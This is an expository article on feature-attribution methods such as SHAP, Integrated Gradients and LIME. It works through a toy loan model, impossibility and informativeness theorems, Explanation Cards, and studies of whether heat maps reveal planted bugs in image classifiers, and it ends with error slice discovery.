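# Explanation methods built for one purpose: debugging, formal verification, recourse, causal inference and fairness, compared with feature attribution

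## What feature attribution computes

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research in which researchers try to explain the outputs of trained models. Its most common tool is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. A bank might use it on a refused loan application, or a hospital on a patient's risk score. Other explanation methods have narrower aims, such as tracing an output back to particular training examples or searching for changes that would get a refused applicant a loan. To judge whether those methods add anything, readers need to know what the attribution numbers mean, which takes some arithmetic.

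### Models, baselines and completeness

A model here is a function that takes a list of features, such as savings and payment history, and returns a number, such as a probability, or 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. A person can read a short function, but most commercially useful models are far too large to read. Researchers therefore use post hoc explanation, which computes something about the trained model without changing it. An explanation is local if it concerns one prediction, such as the prediction for one applicant or one X-ray, rather than the model's overall behaviour.

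Feature attribution is straightforward for a points system. Suppose a lender multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If savings earn 3 points a unit, an applicant whose savings are 10 units above average gets 30 more points from savings than the average applicant. SHAP, the best-known attribution method, gives the same figure for a linear model with independent features, as *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed when it introduced the method.

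The points system already uses two ideas. One is the baseline, the reference input or distribution of inputs against which a method computes the attribution. In the points system, it was the average applicant. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify the need for a baseline by noting that people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Making this comparison with a model requires an input that represents the cause's absence. For an image classifier, Sundararajan et al. suggest an all-black image.

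The other idea is completeness, which means that the scores sum to the prediction minus the average prediction on the baseline, accounting for the whole difference without double counting. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, calls completeness the closest thing the field has to a universal target.

Attribution becomes ambiguous when features interact. If savings help only applicants who also have a good payment history, it is no longer obvious how many points to attribute to savings alone. This can happen even in a very small model.

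### The loan model

A lender assesses each applicant on three yes-or-no features. S is 1 if the applicant has sufficient savings, H is 1 if their payment history is clean, and P is 1 if they live in a favoured postcode. The lender approves the application if S and (H or P) is true.

Three features with two values each make eight possible applicants. The rule approves three of them: the one with only savings and a clean history, the one with only savings and a good postcode, and the one with all three. The baseline treats all eight applicants as equally likely, so the average approval is 3/8.

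For an applicant with none of the three (S = H = P = 0), the output is 0, which is 3/8 below the average. A complete attribution has to divide −3/8 among savings, history and postcode.

### SHAP, step by step

SHAP uses a method from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley developed in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the features. Each feature's attribution is the change in expected output when that feature is revealed, averaged over every order in which the applicant's features could be revealed one at a time.

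To do this one needs the expected output when only some features are known. Write v(T) for the average output when the features in the set T have the applicant's values and the others vary over the baseline. For the refused applicant:

- With nothing known, v is 3/8.
- With only H = 0 known, approval requires both S and P to be 1, which happens a quarter of the time, so v is 1/4. The same holds if only P = 0 is known.
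- With S = 0 known, approval is impossible and v is 0. It is also 0 once H = 0 and P = 0 are both known.

There are six orders. Each row below gives the change in the expected output at the moment when each feature becomes known.

| Order | S | H | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, H, P | −3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| S, P, H | −3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| H, S, P | −1/4 | −1/8 | 0 |
| H, P, S | 0 | −1/8 | −1/4 |
| P, S, H | −1/4 | 0 | −1/8 |
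| P, H, S | 0 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| Average | −5/24 | −1/12 | −1/12 |

The averages are the SHAP values, which are −5/24 for savings and −1/12 each for history and postcode. They sum to −3/8, as completeness requires.

The general formula does the same bookkeeping for n features. With N for the full set of features, the score of feature i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\bigr].$$

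The term in brackets is the change in the prediction from learning feature i when the features in T are already known. The fraction in front of it is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in T come before i.

Lundberg and Lee justify averaging over orders with a uniqueness theorem. They require completeness (which they call local accuracy), a score of zero for any feature that is absent from the input, and consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, that feature's score must not fall. Among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only the Shapley formula meets all three requirements. The theorem takes v as given, though, and much of the judgement lies in choosing v. One can let the unknown features vary freely, or let them vary as they do among people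 who share the known values. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. The loan model's features are independent by construction, but in a real city savings and postcode are correlated, so the two versions of SHAP would give different scores.

### What −5/24 does and doesn't mean

Savings, history and postcode all have negative scores, and the score for savings is by far the largest in magnitude. Changing any one of these features alone still leaves the applicant refused, so saving more would not be enough. The applicant would be approved only with savings and either a clean history or a favoured postcode.

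The arithmetic is correct. SHAP is designed to divide a prediction's difference from the average among the features, and it did that here. The score of −5/24 is an average over states of partial knowledge, most of which have little to do with the applicant's actual position. It does not estimate what would happen if the applicant opened a savings account.

History and postcode also get exactly equal scores, because swapping them leaves the rule unchanged. A lender has an obvious reason to consider history and a doubtful one to consider postcode, but the function doesn't include that difference, so the scores can't reflect it.

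The scores for the same model and applicant also change with the baseline. If the baseline is a single approved person who has savings and a clean history but no favoured postcode, the difference to divide becomes −1. SHAP then gives −1/2 to savings, −1/2 to history and 0 to postcode, because the two people don't differ in postcode. If the baseline is instead someone who has only savings, and is therefore also refused, all three scores are 0. Sarpong and Commey show this with an even simpler function, the product of two numbers, and conclude that anyone who publishes attribution scores should publish the baseline with them.

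### Gradients and LIME

Another way to divide up a neural network's prediction is the plain gradient, which takes the least compute. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) scored the pixels of an image by how fast the output for a class changes as each pixel changes slightly. Gradients fail to divide up the prediction where the function is flat. The loan model shows this once its rule is replaced with a smooth version, such as s(h + p − hp), which matches the original on all eight applicants. At the refused applicant all three gradients are zero. They correctly describe the effect of tiny changes to one feature at a time, but they don't add up to −3/8.

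Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to fix this. Their method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and accumulates the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the changes accumulated along a path add up to the total change. In the loan model, the path runs from (½, ½, ½), where the smooth rule has the value 3/8, to (0, 0, 0), with all three coordinates equal to a value t that falls from ½ to 0. The gradient for savings is 2t − t², and its integral along the path is −(1/4 − 1/24) = −5/24. History and postcode each have the gradient t − t², which integrates to −(1/8 − 1/24) = −1/12.

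These are the SHAP values again. The two methods match here because the smooth rule is linear in each variable taken separately, but they can disagree in general. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced Integrated Gradients, gives the example of min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line. Shapley averaging splits the credit equally between x₁ and x₂. The paper acknowledges that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

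*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model, typically a linear one, to the original model's outputs near one input. LIME uses the simple model's weights as the scores.

The choice between them often depends on how much computation each needs. Exact SHAP needs v for every subset of the features. That is 8 values for the loan model and about a million for 20 features, which is roughly where Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the exact computation is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm for all cases is known or expected. Practitioners therefore estimate the scores by sampling orders at random or fitting a specially weighted regression. Models built from decision trees are an exception, because the TreeSHAP variant computes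 their scores exactly and fast. Integrated Gradients needs only 20 to 300 evaluations of the network, but it also needs gradients, which a collection of trees doesn't have.

### The default tool

SHAP is now the usual choice in applied work. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review for clinical researchers, reports that people often consider it the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions. In surgery, the scoping review *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) found an explanation method in only 56 of its studies (29.5%). Most of those studies ranked features, and SHAP was the most common method. In finance, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that 81% of the firms using AI had some explanation method. General rankings of feature importance (72%)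 and SHAP (64%) were the most popular. Tree-based models were also the most common type in those firms, which probably helps to explain SHAP's popularity there.

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that involved an explanation method. Feature attribution was the most common class of method, at 70.6%, spread over 16 techniques. Just over half of the respondents (52.9%) wanted to debug or improve a model. Most said that explanations had helped significantly (44.1%) or moderately (32.4%).

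That is real evidence of usefulness, but it has limits. The question about helpfulness covered every kind of explanation, not only attribution. About 70% of the respondents worked in universities, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to take part. A more serious problem is that 23.5% had either not evaluated whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were, most of them because the results fitted their expectations. Respondents chose methods for ease of implementation (52.9%) and popularity (47.1%) more often than for the rigorous research behind them (29.4%).

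*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports less favorable results from interviews with 15 specialists in language processing. SHAP (8 of 15) and LIME (7) were again the most common methods, but only 4 of the 15 called their methods sufficient for their goals. The two results are compatible because a tool can help without being sufficient, and the interviewers asked about sufficiency. One interviewee wanted an explanation to identify the data samples behind a wrong decision. A score on an input feature can't do that, however accurate it is, because the formula doesn't include the training data.

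Few people seem to use the tools that could. Only three of the 34 respondents (8.8%) had used training data attribution, which estimates how a model's behaviour would change without particular training examples. The research literature gives them little help. Moshkovitz and colleagues also had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and found 88% agreement when they checked a sample of its answers by hand. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and only 11% included a study with users. Feature attribution was the topic of 18% of the papers, and training data attribution was the topic of 2%.

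Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare explanation methods to a doctor's instruments: an X-ray finds a fracture and a heart monitor an irregular rhythm, and neither gives a general understanding of the patient. On that view one should settle the question before choosing the instrument. People who build, check or live with a model like the lender's have at least five different questions, and −5/24, −1/12, −1/12 settles none of them:

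- What caused this fault, if the model makes a decision that its developers know to be wrong?
- What is guaranteed, in the sense that some of the applicant's features force the refusal whatever the others turn out to be?
- What can I change, as the person who was refused, to get a different decision?
- What causes what in the world outside the model, for example whether more savings would make a borrower likelier to repay?
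- Where does the gap between groups come from, if the lender approves one group more often than another?

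## Why attribution scores can mislead about what a model would do

People who look at attribution scores usually want to predict what the model would do with a different input. SHAP doesn't guarantee that more savings would raise the output when savings have a negative score, or that the model ignores a feature that scores near zero. In the loan model, for example, savings have the largest negative score for the refused applicant, but adding savings alone changes nothing.

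### An example with one feature

Suppose a model computes f(z) = z² from a single feature z, with a baseline spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average output over the baseline is 1/3, and the output at z = −0.8 is 0.64. Because z is the only feature, every complete attribution method must give it the whole difference, 0.64 − 1/3, or about +0.31.

Even in a model as simple as a parabola, a user would be wrong to take this positive score to mean that increasing the feature increases the output. Moving from −0.8 to −0.7 lowers the output from 0.64 to 0.49. At z = +0.8 the score is again +0.31, but the same increase raises the output from 0.64 to 0.81.

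The gradient, 2z, has the correct sign in both places (−1.6 and +1.6). It depends only on the function's behavior immediately around the input, which is what the user asked about. The attribution compares the input with everything in the baseline, most of which is far from it.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is very general. They treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. The user must choose between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near some input. For example, H₀ could be that a small increase in a feature lowers the output, and H₁ that it raises the output. The user sees the attribution scores but not the model, and chooses by some rule, which may involve chance.

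Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Sensitivity is the probability of picking H₁ when H₁ is true, and specificity is the probability of picking H₀ when H₀ is true. Since the user doesn't know which model produced the scores, both numbers refer to the worst case over a class of models. With F₀ for the models in the class that satisfy H₀ and F₁ for those that satisfy H₁,

$$\text{Sens}=\inf_{f\in F_1}P(\text{pick }H_1),\qquad \text{Spec}=\inf_{f\in F_0}P(\text{pick }H_0).$$

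Someone who ignores the scores and picks H₁ 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. For any such guesser the two add up to 1. The theorem is that for every complete and linear attribution method, and a rich enough class of models,

$$\text{Spec}\le 1-\text{Sens}.$$

So no rule for reading the scores does better than guessing in the worst case. Linearity here means that if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

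The main step in the proof is to find two models with the same attribution, one satisfying H₀ and the other H₁. The user sees the same scores in both cases and so picks H₁ with the same probability q. The sensitivity is then at most q and the specificity at most 1 − q.

Such pairs exist under two assumptions. First, the question concerns only a small neighbourhood of the input, while the baseline puts some weight outside it. Second, the model class is rich enough that one can change a model outside the neighbourhood without changing it inside. In the one-feature example, one can draw a short line that passes through 0.64 at z = −0.8 and slopes upward, then raise or lower the function elsewhere until its average is 1/3. The score is +0.31, as for z², but now a small increase in z raises the output. For several features, one can add up one-feature functions built this way, and their scores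 add up too because the attribution method is linear. Neural networks can easily represent such functions.

The same thing can happen with yes-or-no features. Two other lenders could both use savings, history and postcode, with one approving anyone who has at least two of the three and the other approving anyone who has exactly one or all three. Each approves four of the eight possible applicants and refuses the applicant who has none. Because each rule treats the three features alike, SHAP gives that applicant −1/6 for each feature at both lenders. Yet opening a savings account would get the applicant a loan only from the second lender.

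### Tests on trained networks

A worst case may be rare in practice, at least among networks not built to fool SHAP, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on two tasks, using tabular and image data. In the recourse task, the user wants to know whether increasing a feature would move the output in the desired direction. In the spurious-feature task, the user wants to know whether the output responds to a feature at all.

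SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. Plain gradients or LIME did better in some settings. This is consistent with the theorem, because neither gradients nor LIME is complete, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A weakness of gradients is that they describe only very small changes to the input, which is why they were all zero for the refused applicant in the smooth version of the loan model.

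### Shapley values in clinical trials

Bilodeau and colleagues also criticise a use of Shapley values in medicine. James Zou and his colleagues developed Trial Pathfinder, an open-source tool that emulates cancer trials using the records of real patients (Siranosian, 2022, *A conversation with James Zou*). It is used to find out which eligibility criteria a trial could relax. The tool measures outcomes with the hazard ratio, roughly the death rate among treated patients divided by the rate in the comparison group. According to *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment*, it gives each criterion a Shapley value, the average change in the hazard ratio from adding that criterion to the possible combinations of the others. Many common criteria turned out to have very little effect.

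A criterion with a Shapley value near zero may not be safe to drop from a trial, because the value is an average and opposite effects can cancel. Suppose criterion A lowers the hazard ratio by 0.1 when it is the only criterion, and raises it by 0.1 when criterion B already applies. Its Shapley value is zero, but dropping it from a trial that uses both criteria would lower the hazard ratio by 0.1.

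The study's main finding doesn't depend on what any single Shapley value means. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that relaxing the criteria in the emulated lung cancer trials doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the relative risk by 0.05. Those figures describe the relaxed trials as a whole. The individual Shapley values are weaker evidence, so someone who wants to remove one criterion should rerun the analysis without it.

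### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because a linear model's slope is the same everywhere. As in the lender's points system, the SHAP score is the weight times the feature's difference from the average, so a user who knows that difference can recover the weight exactly. But the sign of the score alone doesn't show the sign of the weight. If the model gives savings a positive weight, an applicant with below-average savings gets a negative score for savings.

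For richer classes, the result is about the worst model in the class, so SHAP may still work well on many of the models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result, but any such result depends on which models one expects to meet. The user has one trained model and no easy way to tell whether SHAP works well on it. The scores don't help, since they are the same for the good and bad members of a pair.

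Querying the model does help. To learn whether a small increase in a feature raises the output, one can increase the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues' main practical advice is to define the task concretely first, because repeated evaluations of the model can then outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. For the refused loan applicant, three queries show that no single change leads to approval, and eight queries reveal the entire rule.

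Larger models need sampling, but a few hundred samples can be informative. Suppose an auditor who wants to know whether a feature matters anywhere near an input draws 300 nearby inputs at random, changes the feature in each, and never sees the decision change. If changing the feature altered the decision for at least 1% of the neighbourhood, the chance of seeing no changes would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. SHAP also makes many calls to the model, so a direct test doesn't necessarily take more computation.

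Deciding what to query is harder, because someone has to choose how large a change to test, which region of inputs to test it in, and which other features to change at the same time. Querying also requires access to the model. A bank has that access, but a loan applicant usually has only the decision and whatever explanation the bank sends.

### When an explanation carries information

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study what the recipient of an explanation can learn from it. They start with a class of functions that the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees of depth three. The prediction f(x₀) rules out some of them and leaves a set F_predict. The explanation may rule out more, leaving a smaller set F_explain. It counts as informative only if it makes the set of candidates less flexible, and excluding a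 few odd functions isn't enough to do that.

They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, a standard quantity in learning theory. One draws n random inputs x₁, …, xₙ, gives each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by coin flip, and looks for the function in the class that best matches these meaningless labels:

$$R_n(F)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\sigma}\left[\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\right].$$

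A class that can fit any labels has high complexity. An explanation is informative if R_n(F_explain) is strictly smaller than R_n(F_predict). If the two are equal, the candidates that remain after the explanation can vary on other inputs as much as the candidates before it.

In the loan model, SHAP passes this test very well. With three yes-or-no features, 128 yes-or-no rules refuse the applicant who has none of the features. Only the lender's actual rule gives the scores −5/24, −1/12 and −1/12, so a recipient who knew the baseline and that the lender used one of these rules could work out the whole model, though not just by looking at the scores. Scores of −1/6 for each feature would be less helpful, because at least two rules, those of the lenders described above, produce them.

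The guarantee disappears when the class becomes large. Günther and colleagues proved results for four common kinds of explanation. An anchor is a simple rule that describes a box around the input where most inputs get the same decision. A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that the model would decide differently.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions whose gradients are bounded and change slowly |
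| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions inside the box | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | Even trees of any depth |
| Any input with the other decision | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| The nearest input with the other decision | | Even trees of any depth and continuous functions |

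The SHAP result is the least obvious, because SHAP uses the model's behaviour over large parts of the input space. But with continuous features, the scores at x₀ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. Randomly drawn inputs almost never do, so a deep enough tree can fit any labels on a finite random sample with tiny leaves that contain no such inputs, and its other leaves can be set to keep the scores fixed. The same argument works for sums of deep trees that each use one feature. SHAP is supposed to work best on additive models like these, because each score depends only on its own feature.

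The last row of the table has a practical limitation. Knowing the nearest input with a different decision is informative because it tells the recipient that every closer input gets the same decision. The algorithms people use search for a close input with a different decision but don't prove that it is the closest, so their results don't provide this guarantee.

"Uninformative" is a technical term here, and it is easy to read too much into it. A gradient correctly describes the effect of a vanishingly small change at x₀, but it counts as uninformative for large classes of functions because it restricts the function only at that point. The gradient did well on z² because the slope of z² changes slowly. If the parabola had tiny, steep ripples, the gradient at −0.8 would reflect the ripples and could have either sign. An explanation that counts as informative may still tell us very little, since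 any reduction in complexity qualifies, however small. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet measure how much information an explanation carries, and that informativeness is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

They nevertheless conclude that local explanations in their current form are hard to defend for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses, unless the developer can vouch that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable around the input. Stability helps because it turns a statement about one point into a statement about a region. For instance, gradients with a guarantee of stability are informative even for a class of functions with bounded gradients, where gradients alone are not.

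### Explanation Cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by most of the same team, suggests a way to supply the missing guarantee. Whoever provides an explanation would attach a card that states the region in which it holds and how to read it. The provider has access to the model and can check where the explanation holds, which the recipient can only assume.

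One of their examples is a loan applicant aged 32 with an account balance of $4,000. The bank refuses the loan and suggests a balance of $14,000. The applicant plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34, assuming that the advice will still work at that age. The applicant also assumes that a balance above $14,000 would be accepted, which needn't be true of a complicated model, and may assume that people in similar circumstances would get similar advice. A counterfactual explanation alone supports none of these assumptions.

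Their loan card comes from a decision tree trained on the South German Credit dataset. The applicant has no savings, and the advice is to open a savings account and build it up to 100 DM (Deutsche Mark). According to the card, the advice stays valid for any savings above 100 DM, provided that the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Changes in housing and other credits make no difference, but changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, could alter the decision. Similar applicants who are under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and savings below 100 DM, would get the same refusal and the same advice.

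A bare counterfactual would leave out a condition like the one about the checking account. But someone who opens a savings account might easily open a checking account on the same visit to the bank.

Decision trees make these regions easy to compute. Each input follows a path of yes-or-no tests to a leaf, and those tests define a box in which every input gets the same decision. The box around the suggested input is its region of stability. To find the similar applicants, one shifts that box back by the suggested change and keeps the part that overlaps with the original applicant's own box. Günther and colleagues prove that either region, whatever its size, makes the counterfactual informative even if the model could be any continuous function. An assurance that more savings are always fine isn't enough by itself, because it covers only a line through the input space, and a line has zero probability.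 The card includes the region's size because a tiny region would satisfy the theorem but be useless to an applicant.

In the running example, a card could be very short. If the lender advises the refused applicant to build up savings and a clean payment history, the card would also include a note that this works in any postcode.

The second card, which is more technical, uses SHAP to explain a heart disease model's prediction for one patient to a doctor. It covers the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. For each feature, such as age, it plots the neighbours' SHAP values against the feature and fits a line through them. In one of the paper's examples, the SHAP values for age rise across the neighbours, yet the prediction for the patient falls when age increases and everything else stays fixed. This can happen because the SHAP values of other features can depend on age too, and the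 plot for age leaves those changes out. A doctor would naturally take the rising line to mean that predicted risk rises with age, which is wrong for this patient.

The card adds two dotted lines to expose such cases. The provider varies each neighbour's age and records how the prediction changes. The dotted lines show the largest and smallest of these changes across the region. The doctor can treat the SHAP plot as a fair guide to how age affects the prediction if the lines are close together, but not if they are far apart.

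The dotted lines come from querying the model directly, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. A doctor who only wants to know how age affects the prediction for this patient could look at the patient's own curve and skip the SHAP values. The card adds a check on a plot that many people already use. This check is less strict than the one on the loan card. The dotted lines cover only the 50 neighbours, so another patient in the same region could fall outside them, whereas the tree's box covers every input in it.

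Günther and colleagues built the loan card from a single decision tree, for which the exact region takes little computation to find. For a large neural network, it is difficult to compute a region in which the decision provably never changes. They have not yet tested the cards on users, so it is not known whether applicants and doctors who receive one would draw fewer wrong conclusions.

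## Finding planted bugs in image classifiers

Debugging is one of the main reasons people give for using feature attribution. Image classifiers are convenient for testing this use because a researcher can plant a bug and check whether the explanation reveals it. People usually view an image's pixel scores as a heat map.

### Four planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sort bugs by where they enter. Data contamination is a defect in the training data, model contamination a defect in the trained parameters, and test-time contamination a defect in the finished model's inputs. To create these bugs, the team planted misleading backgrounds and wrong labels in training data, reset parts of a trained network to random values, and gave networks images unlike their training data.

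Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures that placed every bird on a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network could therefore classify the training pictures correctly while ignoring the animals. To check that it had learned this shortcut, they gave it skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them. It labeled the skies "bird" and the forests "dog" 97% of the time.

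They then computed heat maps with 15 methods, including plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP. They scored each map by its structural similarity (SSIM) to an ideal map that gives all the importance to the background. SSIM is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two, both variants of the gradient, scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 on a looser comparison, which weighted the ideal map by each method's own scores for the background alone. A developer would have seen from most of these maps that the background mattered.

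To plant wrong labels, the team flipped 10% of the training labels. For the mislabelled pictures, they compared the maps from this network with the maps from a network trained on the same pictures with correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps gave little sign of which pictures had wrong labels. This makes sense, because the maps score pixels and a wrong label doesn't change the pixels. A dog labelled "bird" still has its ears and muzzle in the same place.

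The methods gave mixed results on the other two faults. When the team reset a network's layers one after another, starting nearest the output, several methods that modify how gradients pass back to the pixels kept producing almost the same maps, so their maps can't reveal a fault in the upper layers. For the unfamiliar images, the team compared maps of clothing pictures from a network trained on clothing with maps of the same pictures from networks trained on other things. Some pairs looked alike, even though for most methods the two maps ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders.

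Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 54 people, most of whom had some experience of machine learning. Participants played a quality tester at a company that sells a dog-breed classifier. They saw pictures, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether the model was ready to sell. SmoothGrad, one of the three methods they saw, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture. The median ratings were:

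| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants clearly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but they mostly cited its predictions rather than the maps. This was also an easy case, because for this study the team had randomised all the training labels, not just 10%, so most of the predictions would have been visibly wrong.

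The model with misleading backgrounds was harder to judge, because the test pictures had the same backgrounds and its predictions would usually have been right. Most participants reported that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model. With Integrated Gradients, the mean rating was slightly higher for this model (3.05) than for the normal one (2.81). With plain gradients, it was lower for this model (2.35) than for the normal one (3.88), so some maps may well have helped. The study had no group without maps, so it is hard to tell how much they helped.

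### Signals that nobody suspects

In the 2020 experiments, the researchers tested for a background they had chosen. A developer with a real model doesn't know what the fault is, or whether there is one. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis in X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

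They trained models on hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and pictures of dogs. In each faulty model, one of three signals gave away one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For bone age, the signal marked children before puberty. To confirm that a model relied on signal c for class j, the team added c to images that the model had put in other classes and measured

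$$\text{spurious score}=P\bigl(f(x\text{ with }c)=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\bigr).$$

They called a model faulty if the score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

They then used SSIM to compare heat maps from four methods: gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network. These are the ranges for the bone-age models:

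| Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on images with the signal, against a map that marks only the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Faulty model against normal model, on images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Faulty model against normal model, on images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

In the top row, the developer already suspects the signal, and a high number is good. A developer who suspects the tag can pick an X-ray that has one, request the map for the class "before puberty", and see the tag highlighted. Blur is much harder to confirm because it has no distinct shape for a map to highlight.

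The middle row covers a developer who doesn't suspect a fault and looks at ordinary images. A high score is bad here, because it means the faulty model's maps look normal. An X-ray without a tag has no tag pixels to highlight, so the map can't show the fault directly. The scores are better than the paper's conclusion suggests. Three of the four methods score below 0.4, which Adebayo and colleagues count as weak similarity, so the faulty model's maps did look different from normal ones. But the developer has no healthy model to compare against, and couldn't tell from a strange-looking map that the tag was the cause.

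The bottom row measures false alarms. On images with a tag, the normal model's maps moderately resembled the faulty model's, even though the normal model ignored the tag. The result was even worse on the dog pictures, where the gradient map was more similar to a map of the tag alone for the model that didn't rely on the tag (0.76) than for the model that did (0.71).

This casts doubt on some well-known successes of attribution. In 2019, researchers found that a heat map for a classifier that told horses from cars highlighted a photographer's watermark, and many people took this as evidence that such maps can expose what a model has learned. *Feature salience* (2026) disputes the inference, arguing that the scores depend on how salient a feature is, not on how informative it is for the task. The impossibility theorem in the previous section also rules out a general guarantee for complete and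 linear methods such as SHAP. Querying the model directly, as the team's own spurious score does, is a better way to confirm a suspicion, but someone still has to think of the tag first.

The 2022 paper also included a study with 200 people. The team told one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, influential training examples, TCAV scores, or no explanation. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user supplies, such as "hospital tag", so it too can only test for signals the user has thought of.

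Participants who did not know about the possible signals gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. The explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among participants who did know, only the TCAV users rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

### Searching the errors instead

Error slice discovery is a method built for finding unknown faults, and it starts from the model's mistakes. An error slice is a coherent group of inputs on which a model errs more often than it does overall. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define it formally. With ℓ for the model's loss, which can be as simple as 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, a group S must satisfy

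$$\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid S]>\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\varepsilon,$$

where ε is a chosen margin, and the group should be as coherent as possible. Without coherence, the set of all mistakes would qualify, which would tell a developer nothing new. The search uses validation data, meaning labelled examples held back from training, because networks often fit their training data almost perfectly and make few mistakes there.

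The loan model can have an error slice too. Suppose experts review 80 past applications, ten for each of the eight kinds of applicant, and conclude that the lender should have required both savings and a clean history. The lender's rule is then wrong only about the ten applicants with savings and a favoured postcode but no clean history, so its overall accuracy is 87.5%.

Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, present a method that would find this fault in five steps:

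1. Choose attributes. The lender already has three. For images, a language model that can process pictures proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole, partly by comparing pairs of pictures.
2. Give every example a tag for each attribute, such as "savings: yes" or "background clutter: high".
3. List the groups that share one tag, then two, then three. Adding a tag can only shrink a group, so the program drops any group with fewer than 10 examples, along with all its subgroups. The lender has 26 groups, and all of them are large enough.
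4. Remove any group on which the model does better than on a broader group that contains it.
5. Keep the groups whose accuracy is more than 20 percentage points below the overall figure. For the lender, this means below 67.5%.

No single tag isolates the fault. Accuracy is 75% for applicants with savings, for those with a favoured postcode, and for those without a clean history. It falls to 50% for applicants with any two of these tags and to 0% for those with all three. The search therefore returns four slices, the least accurate of which describes the fault exactly.

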